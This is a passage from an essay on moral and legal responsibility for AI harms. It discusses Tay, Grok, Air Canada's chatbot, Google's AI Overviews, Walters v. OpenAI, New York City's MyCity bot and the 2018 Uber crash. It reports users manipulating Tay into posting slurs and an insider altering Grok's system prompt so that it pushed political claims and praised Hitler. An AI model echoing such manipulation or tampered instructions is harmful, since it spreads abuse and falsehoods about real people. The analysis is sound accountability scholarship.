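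The email is harder to defend, though "blame the victim" is an odd description of it. Microsoft was right that the users who fed slurs to Tay had behaved badly. The victims were people like Zoë Quinn, a game developer and frequent target of Gamergate, whom Tay called a "whore" after another user prompted it. Quinn also held designers responsible, writing that they have failed if they do not ask how someone could use their product to hurt people.

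Blaming the users also does not make Microsoft less to blame, because blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among them. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that the usual problem with harm from AI is "responsibility abundance", in which many people are responsible and the difficulty is dealing with them all in practice. This description fits Tay better than Matthias's does. The users who typed the slurs, the staff who built and tested the bot and the managers who approved the launch all contributed to what it posted. But the users were numerous and mostly anonymous, while Microsoft was a single company with a press office, so Microsoft was the one that had to answer.

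### Whether Microsoft should have seen it coming

Microsoft had some reason to be confident in Tay. It had already released a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which Lee said some 40 million people used. BuzzFeed News reported that Microsoft "never saw anything like this" with the similar bots it had released in China and Japan. Lee also wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay "specifically to make interacting with Tay a positive experience".

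That last phrase probably explains a good deal, because a test of whether people enjoy a chatbot can go well without showing what happens when they try to make it misbehave. XiaoIce was also weak evidence of how Tay would fare on Twitter. Neff and Nagy point out that it ran on Chinese social networks that were less public than Twitter, which had a well-known harassment problem. On Twitter, a user who got Tay to post a slur had an audience, which gave people a motive to try.

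There were warnings too. Neff and Nagy cite research from 2001 that found people tended to dominate chatbots, treat them rudely and assume they were stupid. The Washington Post (2016) reported that researchers had fed the entire Urban Dictionary, a slang website, to IBM's question-answering system Watson, and had to remove it because Watson could not tell polite language from profanity. In 2015 Google's photo software had labelled pictures of black people as "gorillas".

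Microsoft had foreseen part of the problem. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, the company had given Tay prepared replies on some sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, a black man whom a police officer had put in a chokehold. So someone at Microsoft knew that users would raise race and politics, and that Tay could not safely generate its own replies on them. It is hard to see why the same person or a colleague would not also have expected users to bring up Hitler.

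Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, make the fullest case against the company. They discuss "learning software", meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. They agree with Matthias that makers cannot predict what such programs will do, but draw the opposite conclusion. Because makers know this in advance, Miller and colleagues argue, they should expect surprises and guard against them before release. They argue that makers who fail to do so are reckless, and that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse" but is itself an ethical lapse.

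The paper's principle seems too broad. AlphaGo's designers could not predict its moves either, but letting it play Go was not reckless. Tay was dangerous because it was unpredictable, could choose its words freely and had an audience of strangers. The paper's practical criticisms are narrower and more convincing, because they concern things Microsoft could have done at the time.

The main one is monitoring. They argue that if people had checked Tay's posts in the first 24 hours, the public would have seen none of the offensive ones, and the attackers would have concluded that their method did not work. Azeem Azhar, an AI expert quoted in Fortune (2016), likewise suggested moderating Tay by hand for the first few days, "even if that had meant slower responses", or blocking a list of terms. Tay posted nearly 100 times a minute, so at ten seconds per post, checking everything would have taken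 about 17 people working at once. Microsoft could have afforded this, or could have made Tay post less.

A list of blocked words would have taken less work but missed more. The sentence about Gervais, for example, contains no swear words or slurs. Blocking every mention of Hitler would have stopped it, but would also have blocked some innocent conversations about history. Smerity thinks a company that would not want its human staff tweeting about Hitler should have accepted that loss.

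Miller and colleagues also propose four duties for anyone who makes learning software that deals with the public: to control what it learns from at first, to accept better laws and oversight like that of the review boards that approve university experiments on people, to be open about what they do not know, and to test for longer than they would test ordinary software. They note that a university board would probably have rejected Tay, whose "experiment" included people who had never volunteered. They offer a better model in Candid, a social network that used learning software to hold back users' hostile posts. But Candid avoided Tay's risks partly because its software did not converse with anybody, which was Tay's purpose.

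On Zimmerman's strict view of ignorance, probably no one at Microsoft was to blame, since nothing on the public record shows that anyone knowingly skipped a test. The team is easier to blame on Sher's view, because it tested mainly for positive experiences, and that oversight, which Lee conceded, arguably reflected its own priorities.

### How the public assigned blame

Neff and Nagy studied how Twitter users interpreted the affair. They collected 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, that commented on Tay's actions or personality between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, and compared their separate interpretations to catch blind spots.

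They found two broad reactions. Some users saw Tay as a victim, either a naive creature that bad people had corrupted or a mirror of a society that was "not looking good". One asked why Microsoft should apologise, since prejudice is learned. Others saw Tay as a threat and compared it to Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

The first of these reactions blames humanity at large, and the second blames technology that has escaped control. Neither gives much attention to the people who designed the bot, or to the company's decision to put it on Twitter with a particular set of filters. The designer Caroline Sinders, however, wrote that if people can teach a bot to be racist, "that's on you", meaning the bot's makers.

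The study does not give the number of tweets in each theme, so it cannot show which reaction was more common or how many people blamed Microsoft. It also covers only people who chose to tweet about Tay.

Neff and Nagy argue that Tay's posts came from "symbiotic agency". When people get things done through others, psychologists call it proxy agency, and here users and software acted through each other. The trolls needed Tay to broadcast their words, and Tay's replies depended on what users wrote. This is a fair description of how the posts came about, but it doesn't settle who is to blame, because two parties can depend on each other completely while only one of them knows what it is doing.

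### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Some philosophers think people can answer for harm that was not their fault by *taking* responsibility for it. These philosophers disagree mainly about when someone has to do this and whether it is optional.

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a person can voluntarily accept blame in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does. Champagne has since argued that the commitment must come before release, because developers can make excuses afterwards.

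Maximilian Kiener thinks that people can also take responsibility afterwards. He describes this as a power to change what they owe others by saying so, much as giving consent changes what others may do. Kiener (2025) also defends "strict moral answerability", the idea that someone can owe others an answer for a harm without having been at fault. The term recalls strict liability.

Goetze treats it as more of a duty. In his example, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did nothing wrong, but people expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up, and would think badly of them if they only scolded the child. Goetze attributes this to "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. The parents helped to shape the child, even though the child acted on its own.

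He argues that computing professionals stand in a similar relation to their systems. They choose the training data, set the goals and decide when training is finished, so what the system does partly reflects their intentions, and they are usually best placed to foresee and correct its errors. When it causes harm, they should therefore apologise, try to make amends, explain what happened and change the system, even if nobody can fairly blame them. This duty is stronger when the connection is closer, and refusing to fulfil it may be a further wrong.

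Gunkel finds it unsatisfying that Microsoft apologised for Tay as a parent would for a badly behaved daughter. Goetze, whose own example of parents is very similar, considers this a perfectly good form of responsibility, provided that the parent does more than apologise.

Lee's apology only partly meets this standard. He apologised promptly and in public, on behalf of the whole company. He promised not to bring Tay back until Microsoft could better anticipate malicious use, although Tay's accidental return five days later suggests that the company still had poor control over the account. He offered nothing specific to the people Tay had insulted. He also did not say what the "vulnerability" was, which outsiders needed to know to judge how bad the oversight was. If it was the repeat function, it was an embarrassingly simple vulnerability.

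The apology fails Champagne's test because Microsoft made no such commitment before the launch. It was easy for Lee to accept "full responsibility," because he attached no consequences to it and nobody outside the company had a say in what they should be.

A more basic difficulty with using Tay as an example here is that Lee took responsibility for an *oversight*, which is a fault. Theories of taking responsibility without fault are meant for cases like the blameless parents, whereas a careless company should admit its fault rather than make a generous gesture. The theories are more useful for the remaining posts, such as the one about Gervais, which even a careful team might not have prevented. Microsoft still had to apologise for those, because no one else could.

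### Grok and the unnamed employee

Grok answers users who mention it in posts on X. By 2025, far fewer firms were involved in Grok than in most AI products, because xAI had developed the model, built the bot and bought the platform where it posted. Like other chatbots of its generation, Grok follows a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the company places before each conversation.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 am Pacific time. The change had bypassed the usual review and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which the company said violated its policies and values. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without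 review and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

xAI gave the time of the change to within minutes but did not say who made it, why, or what happened to that person. There may be decent reasons for this, since naming one employee invites harassment and can distract from the managers who let a single person alter what a public bot tells millions of people. But xAI did not name those managers either. It had also had a warning in February, when users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI executive blamed a new employee for adding it without asking.

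A worse failure came on 8 July, when Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI apologised four days later for the bot's "horrific behavior". It traced the cause to an update to the code that feeds instructions to Grok. The update was active for 16 hours and restored outdated instructions, including that Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people and should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok therefore echoed extremist views when a thread contained them.

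This was a fuller explanation than Lee's, because xAI quoted the instructions it blamed. But xAI did not say who had written them, who had approved the update, or why the checks it had promised in May had not caught it. It also stressed that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. A separate prompt, which xAI had published in early July, included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company deleted that line on the day of the scandal, which suggests that the old code was perhaps not the only possible cause.

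### Configuration and learning

Both of xAI's explanations describe a configuration fault, which is a fault in something a person wrote or set, such as an instruction, a filter or a permission. Tay's repeat function was also a configuration fault. In its early statements, however, Microsoft presented Tay as a case of a learning fault, which lies in what a system has absorbed from data.

The difference affects all three questions about responsibility. Whoever writes an instruction can read it before it takes effect, so it is reasonable to ask what that person knew and intended. A company that keeps proper records can find out who changed a line and when, as xAI evidently did in May. It can also repair the fault by deleting the line. A learned fault may have no line to delete, because thousands of users or millions of documents may each have contributed a little. Miller and colleagues warn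 that developers may not know which part of a neural network produced the behaviour or how to alter it quickly.

So when a company blames a failure on configuration, it limits responsibility to its own staff. It can't use Matthias's argument to excuse itself, because the cause was entirely within human control.

The two kinds of fault often occur together, though. xAI's instructions told Grok to offend people and match their tone, but did not mention Hitler. Grok could produce "MechaHitler" only because its model had learned from text in which such things appear. Whoever restored the old instructions probably did not foresee that exact result, which partly excuses the specific output but is a poor excuse for the failure as a whole. Tay was well known in the industry by 2025, and telling Grok to copy the tone of strangers on X came close to deliberately repeating Microsoft's mistake.

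### What regulators did about Grok

Regulators have mostly pursued the companies rather than looking for the individual who changed a line. The day after the July posts, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content for insulting President Erdoğan, and Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report the bot to the European Commission. In November 2025, Paris prosecutors widened an investigation of X to include a Grok post in French that repeated a Holocaust deniers' claim about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. They searched X's Paris offices the following February.

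The largest inquiries followed a different abuse, in which users around the start of 2026 had Grok edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to remove their clothes. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. The Commission asked, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's functions to its platform, as EU law requires of very large platforms. Miller and colleagues had asked for much the same kind of assessment after Tay, when Microsoft had no such duty and could decide how much to explain.

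## Air Canada and Google: courts that treat a chatbot's words as the company's

People misled or defamed by a chatbot can go to court without waiting for a regulator to act. Between 2024 and 2026, a Canadian tribunal and two German courts held companies responsible for what their automated systems had told people, while a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for the developer, OpenAI. The outcomes differed largely because the claimants had to prove different things.

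### A bereavement fare in British Columbia

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares offered after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could still apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that customers could not get the discount after their trip.

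Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount within a week. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

- Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
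- The chatbot's answer was misleading, since it contradicted the airline's policy.
- Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer. The airline could not explain why its "Bereavement travel" page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of a website against another.
- Moffatt lost money as a result, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

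Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot". Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He took the instrumental view that a chatbot is just part of the airline's website, and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site.

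The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's paraphrase of Air Canada's argument, though *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes it as the airline's own. The airline's actual argument was more extreme in one way, because it would have covered human staff too. Air Canada may have been thinking of a term in its tariff, its standard contract with passengers, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant pages.

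Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. (The fares and taxes he lists actually come to C$670.88 in damages, so two slips in the addition cost Moffatt C$20.)

Hedley (2024) called this a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis in an email to fellow legal academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. That seems fair, particularly on negligence. Rivers did not identify anything Air Canada should have done differently, such as testing the chatbot against the airline's policies, and came close to inferring carelessness from the wrong answer alone.

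Air Canada also did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools, but this chatbot may have been such a tool. Moffatt used it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the answer could easily have been a sentence that an employee wrote and forgot to update. If so, the chatbot did not behave unpredictably, but the type of chatbot made no difference to Moffatt's claim.

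### Google's summaries before a Munich court

The German case involved no such doubt. It concerned Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear with ordinary search results. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") when someone typed a Munich publisher's name. The overview for that search began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name to avoid identification.

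Google's system had confused the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with other companies. Its main source was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form. They filled it in, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text.

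On 28 May, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), granted an interim injunction that forbids Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publishers did not have to prove fault, because German law lets people demand an end to an infringement of their rights even if no one was careless. Google therefore mainly argued that the words were not its own.

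Google argued that it only displayed other people's information, so it had to act only when someone alerted it to an obvious violation. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted this argument for ordinary search results in 2018, because a search engine cannot reasonably check every page it links to. In 2013 the same court had ruled that Google had to act on its suggested search terms only after it knew of a possible violation, even though Google's own program generated the terms.

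The Munich court thought an overview went well beyond either of these. Google's system had evaluated the search results in its own words and under its own headings, and had given advice on what to do about the supposed scam. The overview also contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The court reasoned that Google had chosen to offer this AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms. Google could also check an overview against the pages it was based on, without contacting the people who wrote them. The court added that people can search the internet perfectly well without overviews, so making Google liable for them would not threaten search itself.

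The judges also worried that if Google had to act only on obvious violations, people would have no remedy against a false statement that took some work to disprove, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the claims. No human had written the false statement, but the injunction is still compatible with Matthias's argument, because it orders Google to stop repeating a falsehood without blaming anyone for it.

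Google's other defences also failed. It argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared an overview to a newspaper's front page, which can make a publisher liable even if readers would find the truth inside. It added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link. Google also pointed out that the text had changed, and that a newer overview warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. But Google had not given a binding promise, and the system's unpredictability counted against it because the court could not rule out that its algorithms would generate the old claims again.

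The judges accepted that Google can invoke freedom of expression, but gave it less weight because an algorithm's output does not express anyone's convictions. Some accounts make the ruling sound broader, such as Security Management's report that the court found AI statements have no free speech protection. The judges also did not decide whether Google must check overviews before anyone complains, since these publishers had complained twice.

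The ruling is not final. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026), and there seems to have been no decision on an appeal by early December.

A court in Aachen has since ruled the same way in a case about AI Mode, another Google feature that generates answers. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that AI Mode attributed another former professor's criminal conviction and suspension from work to a doctor who had been a professor at a university hospital. The doctor wrote to Google the day he found out, and Google replied that it would do nothing. The court then banned the false answers.

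### Why OpenAI won in Georgia

The dispute in Georgia also began with a false accusation. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT accurately summarised the extracts he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, ChatGPT replied that it could not open the link. After several more attempts it produced a summary anyway, in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl established within an hour and a half that this was false.

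Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI argued early on that ChatGPT's output did not count as publication. Judge Tracie Cason let the case continue without giving reasons, but in May 2025 she ruled for OpenAI on three independent grounds.

One reason was that the output had no defamatory meaning. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader could take it as fact. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he had seen OpenAI's warnings and ChatGPT's reply that it could not open the link. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the claim without checking.

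Walters also failed to prove fault. He had to show at least negligence, meaning that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. He offered no evidence of what reasonable care would be, and did not rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. He argued that releasing a chatbot known to make things up was itself negligent. Critics of the responsibility gap say much the same about unpredictable systems in general, but Cason rejected the argument because it amounted to strict liability. She wrote that it would stop a developer from running a language model at all, "no matter the care it took". Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", roughly that OpenAI knew the claim was probably false. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), he had no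 evidence that anyone there could have known.

Finally, Walters admitted that he had suffered no harm. He could not claim punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Cason judged OpenAI by the standard of a reasonable publisher and found that Walters had not shown it fell short. She did not hold that the words belonged to someone else, so her ruling is easier to reconcile with the Munich one than the results suggest. The German publishers wanted a false statement stopped, did not need to prove fault and had complained twice. A claimant in Georgia who lost work because an employer believed ChatGPT, and whose complaints OpenAI ignored, would have a much better case than Walters did.

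People disagree more about how much weight warnings should carry. AEI, a think tank, approves of the result because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what a chatbot tells them. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to settle much, but notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing one. Warnings protect the person being discussed if they stop readers from believing a falsehood, as they helped to do with Riehl. But many readers ignore them, and someone who loses a job offer because a reader believed a falsehood never agreed to any terms of service.

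### Neither carrier nor publisher

These disputes draw on an old distinction between carriers and publishers. Schneier gives the example of a phone company, a carrier that transmits whatever callers say and is not liable for it. A newspaper is a publisher because it chooses what to print and is liable if that is defamatory. He complains that internet companies have claimed to be whichever suited them at the time, helped by a US statute that shields them from liability for what other people post.

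The distinction assumes that a person chose the words. It is reasonable to excuse a carrier because the victim can pursue the speaker instead, and to hold a newspaper responsible because its staff could have read the article and decided not to print it. Generated text fits neither case. No outside person wrote Google's false claims about the Munich publishers, and presumably no one at the company read them before they appeared.

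Schneier concludes that AI summaries should be treated as publishing. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, so it should not escape liability by using software instead. Otherwise companies would have a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with AI even where the AI was worse. He also describes the software as exercising editorial discretion, which is debatable, but his argument about incentives doesn't depend on that claim.

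The comparison with newspapers is harder to apply when deciding how much care is enough. An editor can read every article before it goes to print. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, and tests in early 2026 found mistakes in about 10% of its overviews. Schneier calculates from these figures that Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries a second. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, so the true figure is lower, but human editors still could not check even a small fraction of the overviews.

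If courts required a newspaper's level of care, developers would be negligent for almost every sentence their models generate. A large developer would almost never be negligent under a standard based on what is normal in the AI industry, since, as Goldman points out, OpenAI essentially sets that standard itself. An order like the Munich one avoids this problem because it only requires the company to stop repeating a particular falsehood.

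But such an order does not compensate anyone for harm already done. One of Google's overviews falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender, and his lawsuit in Ontario was still under way in June 2026. Cases like his may force courts to decide how careful a company must be before anyone complains.

### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity online service to give business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. The following March, reporters found that it was advising business owners to break the law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) describes answers that businesses could take their workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Taking tips and refusing cash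 are illegal in the city, and turning away voucher holders nearly always is. There is no sign that any official had written this advice, but it appeared on the city's website.

The city could not easily disown the chatbot. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, had alluded to the Air Canada case at a panel that same month and said, "That can't happen to government." Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that Mayor Eric Adams admitted the answers were "wrong in some areas", but he kept the chatbot online while staff worked on it.

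The city also changed the notice on the page to call the chatbot a "beta product" and tell people not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. But when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. A disclaimer is an odd remedy for a service that people are supposed to trust, and it doesn't help a waiter whose employer has followed the chatbot's advice and kept the tips.

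No court seems to have decided whether the city would have to compensate that waiter, or a shopkeeper it fined for following its chatbot's advice. Officials answered to journalists, auditors and voters instead. The city comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* found that the chatbot appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information and that the city had managed the contracts poorly.

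In January 2026, nearly two years after the first reports about the chatbot, New York City's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and planned to shut it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot We Caught Telling Businesses* (2026). He presented the shutdown as a way to save about half a million dollars.

### The organisation and its supplier

In all these cases, a named organisation had presented the words as its own, so nobody had to search for a responsible individual. Moffatt won without learning who had built the chatbot or how it worked. The Munich publishers did not have to find the engineer whose decision led to the mix-up, or show that there was one. Even Walters knew whom to sue. The problem of many hands still existed inside these organisations, but the claimants did not have to solve it.

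The rulings do not settle how to divide responsibility between an organisation that deploys a chatbot and the company that supplies its model. The question did not come up in Munich or Georgia, because Google and OpenAI were offering their own AI. The *Moffatt* decision does not mention a supplier. New York's chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the firm Nuvalence had worked on it with the city, but the mayor had to answer reporters' questions about it.

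The Munich court's reasoning is harder to apply when several firms are behind a chatbot. The court held Google responsible both because it had chosen to offer the AI and because nobody else could influence the algorithms. If a shop puts another company's model on its website, the shop has chosen to offer it, but the supplier has most of the influence over how it works. A court could reasonably hold the shop liable just for offering the chatbot, much as Rivers did with Air Canada, or it could let the customer sue the supplier as well.

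Whether the shop could then recover its money from the supplier would depend largely on their contract, though warnings may matter too. OpenAI's terms tell users that they must check output for accuracy, and its warnings helped it against Walters. Those warnings could also count against a business that uses OpenAI's model to serve customers, since it would struggle to claim it didn't know the model makes mistakes. Such a business may have to pay its customers for errors that it could prevent only by switching the chatbot off.

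## Uber's test car, 2018: blame falls on the nearest person

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody needed to find an individual to blame in the chatbot cases, but here the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was an obvious candidate because she was sitting behind the wheel. She was convicted of a crime, and Uber was never charged.

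The car was a Volvo XC90 in which Uber had installed its own experimental driving system. Uber was testing the system on public roads and had not put it on sale. Vasquez's job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had recorded what its sensors detected, what its software planned and where Vasquez was looking, so investigators had far better records than most people harmed by an AI system can expect to get.

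### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit, when its radar first detected Herzberg from about 107 metres away. The software then kept changing its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
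| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from the usual goal of that kind of object. It predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane, for example, but assigned no goal to an unknown object and treated it as stationary. Whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using that object's previous positions. So it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them stationary or moving alongside the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

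At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it detected an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases while it checked the hazard and the driver had a chance to take over. The company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. But the software did not alert the driver when this second began.

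When the second was over, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it.

The lost second mattered because the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. The car needed about 21 metres to stop if it braked as hard as Tempe police estimated it could on that road. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. Uber's software, however, was limited to about three-quarters of that braking force.

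Volvo had also fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched these off whenever its own software was driving. Both companies considered Volvo's system incompatible with Uber's, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash with a dummy on a closed course, and the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed down significantly.

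Uber had fixed the incompatibility by the time it resumed testing, nine months after the crash. It had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's braking commands would take priority.

### What Vasquez was doing

Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off. Her video service account streamed a television show from 9:16 pm until 9:59 pm, a minute after the crash. A camera facing her showed that she was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until one second before it.

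The phone was outside the camera's view, so the Board had to infer what Vasquez was looking at. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let drivers report problems. The tablet's records showed that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes.

The Board calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The road was lit and nothing blocked the view. In a police test four nights later, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 metres. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for, so the Board's estimate is better evidence of what Vasquez could have done.

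### The failings the Board found

The Board does not assign blame, and federal law bars its reports from being used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. It does, however, identify a "probable cause" and contributing factors. In this case it found failings in five parties:

- Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The Board called this the probable cause.
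- Uber assessed safety risks poorly, supervised its drivers ineffectively and did too little about "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop paying enough attention to a machine that rarely fails. The Board attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture.
- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk in front of an approaching car. She had methamphetamine in her blood, which may have impaired her judgement.
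- Arizona's transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently. Developers did not have to submit a safety plan if someone was in the car.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, let developers choose whether to submit safety reports and did not evaluate the ones it received. The Board criticised this but did not list it among the causes of the crash.

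Uber had many safety failings. Its self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in that field. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at drivers, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's footage. The company had rewarded her for good performance in late 2017.

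Calling Vasquez's distraction the cause and Uber's decisions contributing factors is partly a judgement about whose job it was to prevent the crash. Herzberg would probably have survived if Vasquez had been watching the road, and probably also if Volvo's emergency braking had been on. That alone does not make either failure more important than the other.

### One conviction

A county prosecutor investigated Uber and cleared it of criminal charges, according to Awad and Levine (2020). Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide, which ABC15 reports carried a minimum sentence of one year in prison. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under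 the plea deal, her conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

Only Vasquez was prosecuted, but Uber still had to answer for the crash in other ways. Arizona's governor suspended its testing in the state, and the company gave investigators its data and explained how its software worked.

### Was she a moral crumple zone?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) develops the idea of a moral crumple zone by examining several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. According to a summary published by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, this can happen by accident or by design.

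The description fits Vasquez. She had no control over how the software classified Herzberg, whether it delayed braking or whether Volvo's safety system was on, and she didn't decide to work alone. Uber had also given her a task that people do badly. The Board found that research consistently shows humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which gave her plenty of time to become complacent.

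There is still a strong case that Vasquez deserved blame. She controlled where she looked and where she put her phone, and she did not need to understand the software to know that someone could die if she didn't watch the road. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, including on how to watch for jaywalkers, and using a phone while driving was a firing offence. She and other drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers.

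Complacency is also only a partial excuse. The show was already streaming about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply drift during a dull drive. Months of uneventful trips may explain why she thought this was safe, but choosing to put on a show is harder to excuse than losing focus.

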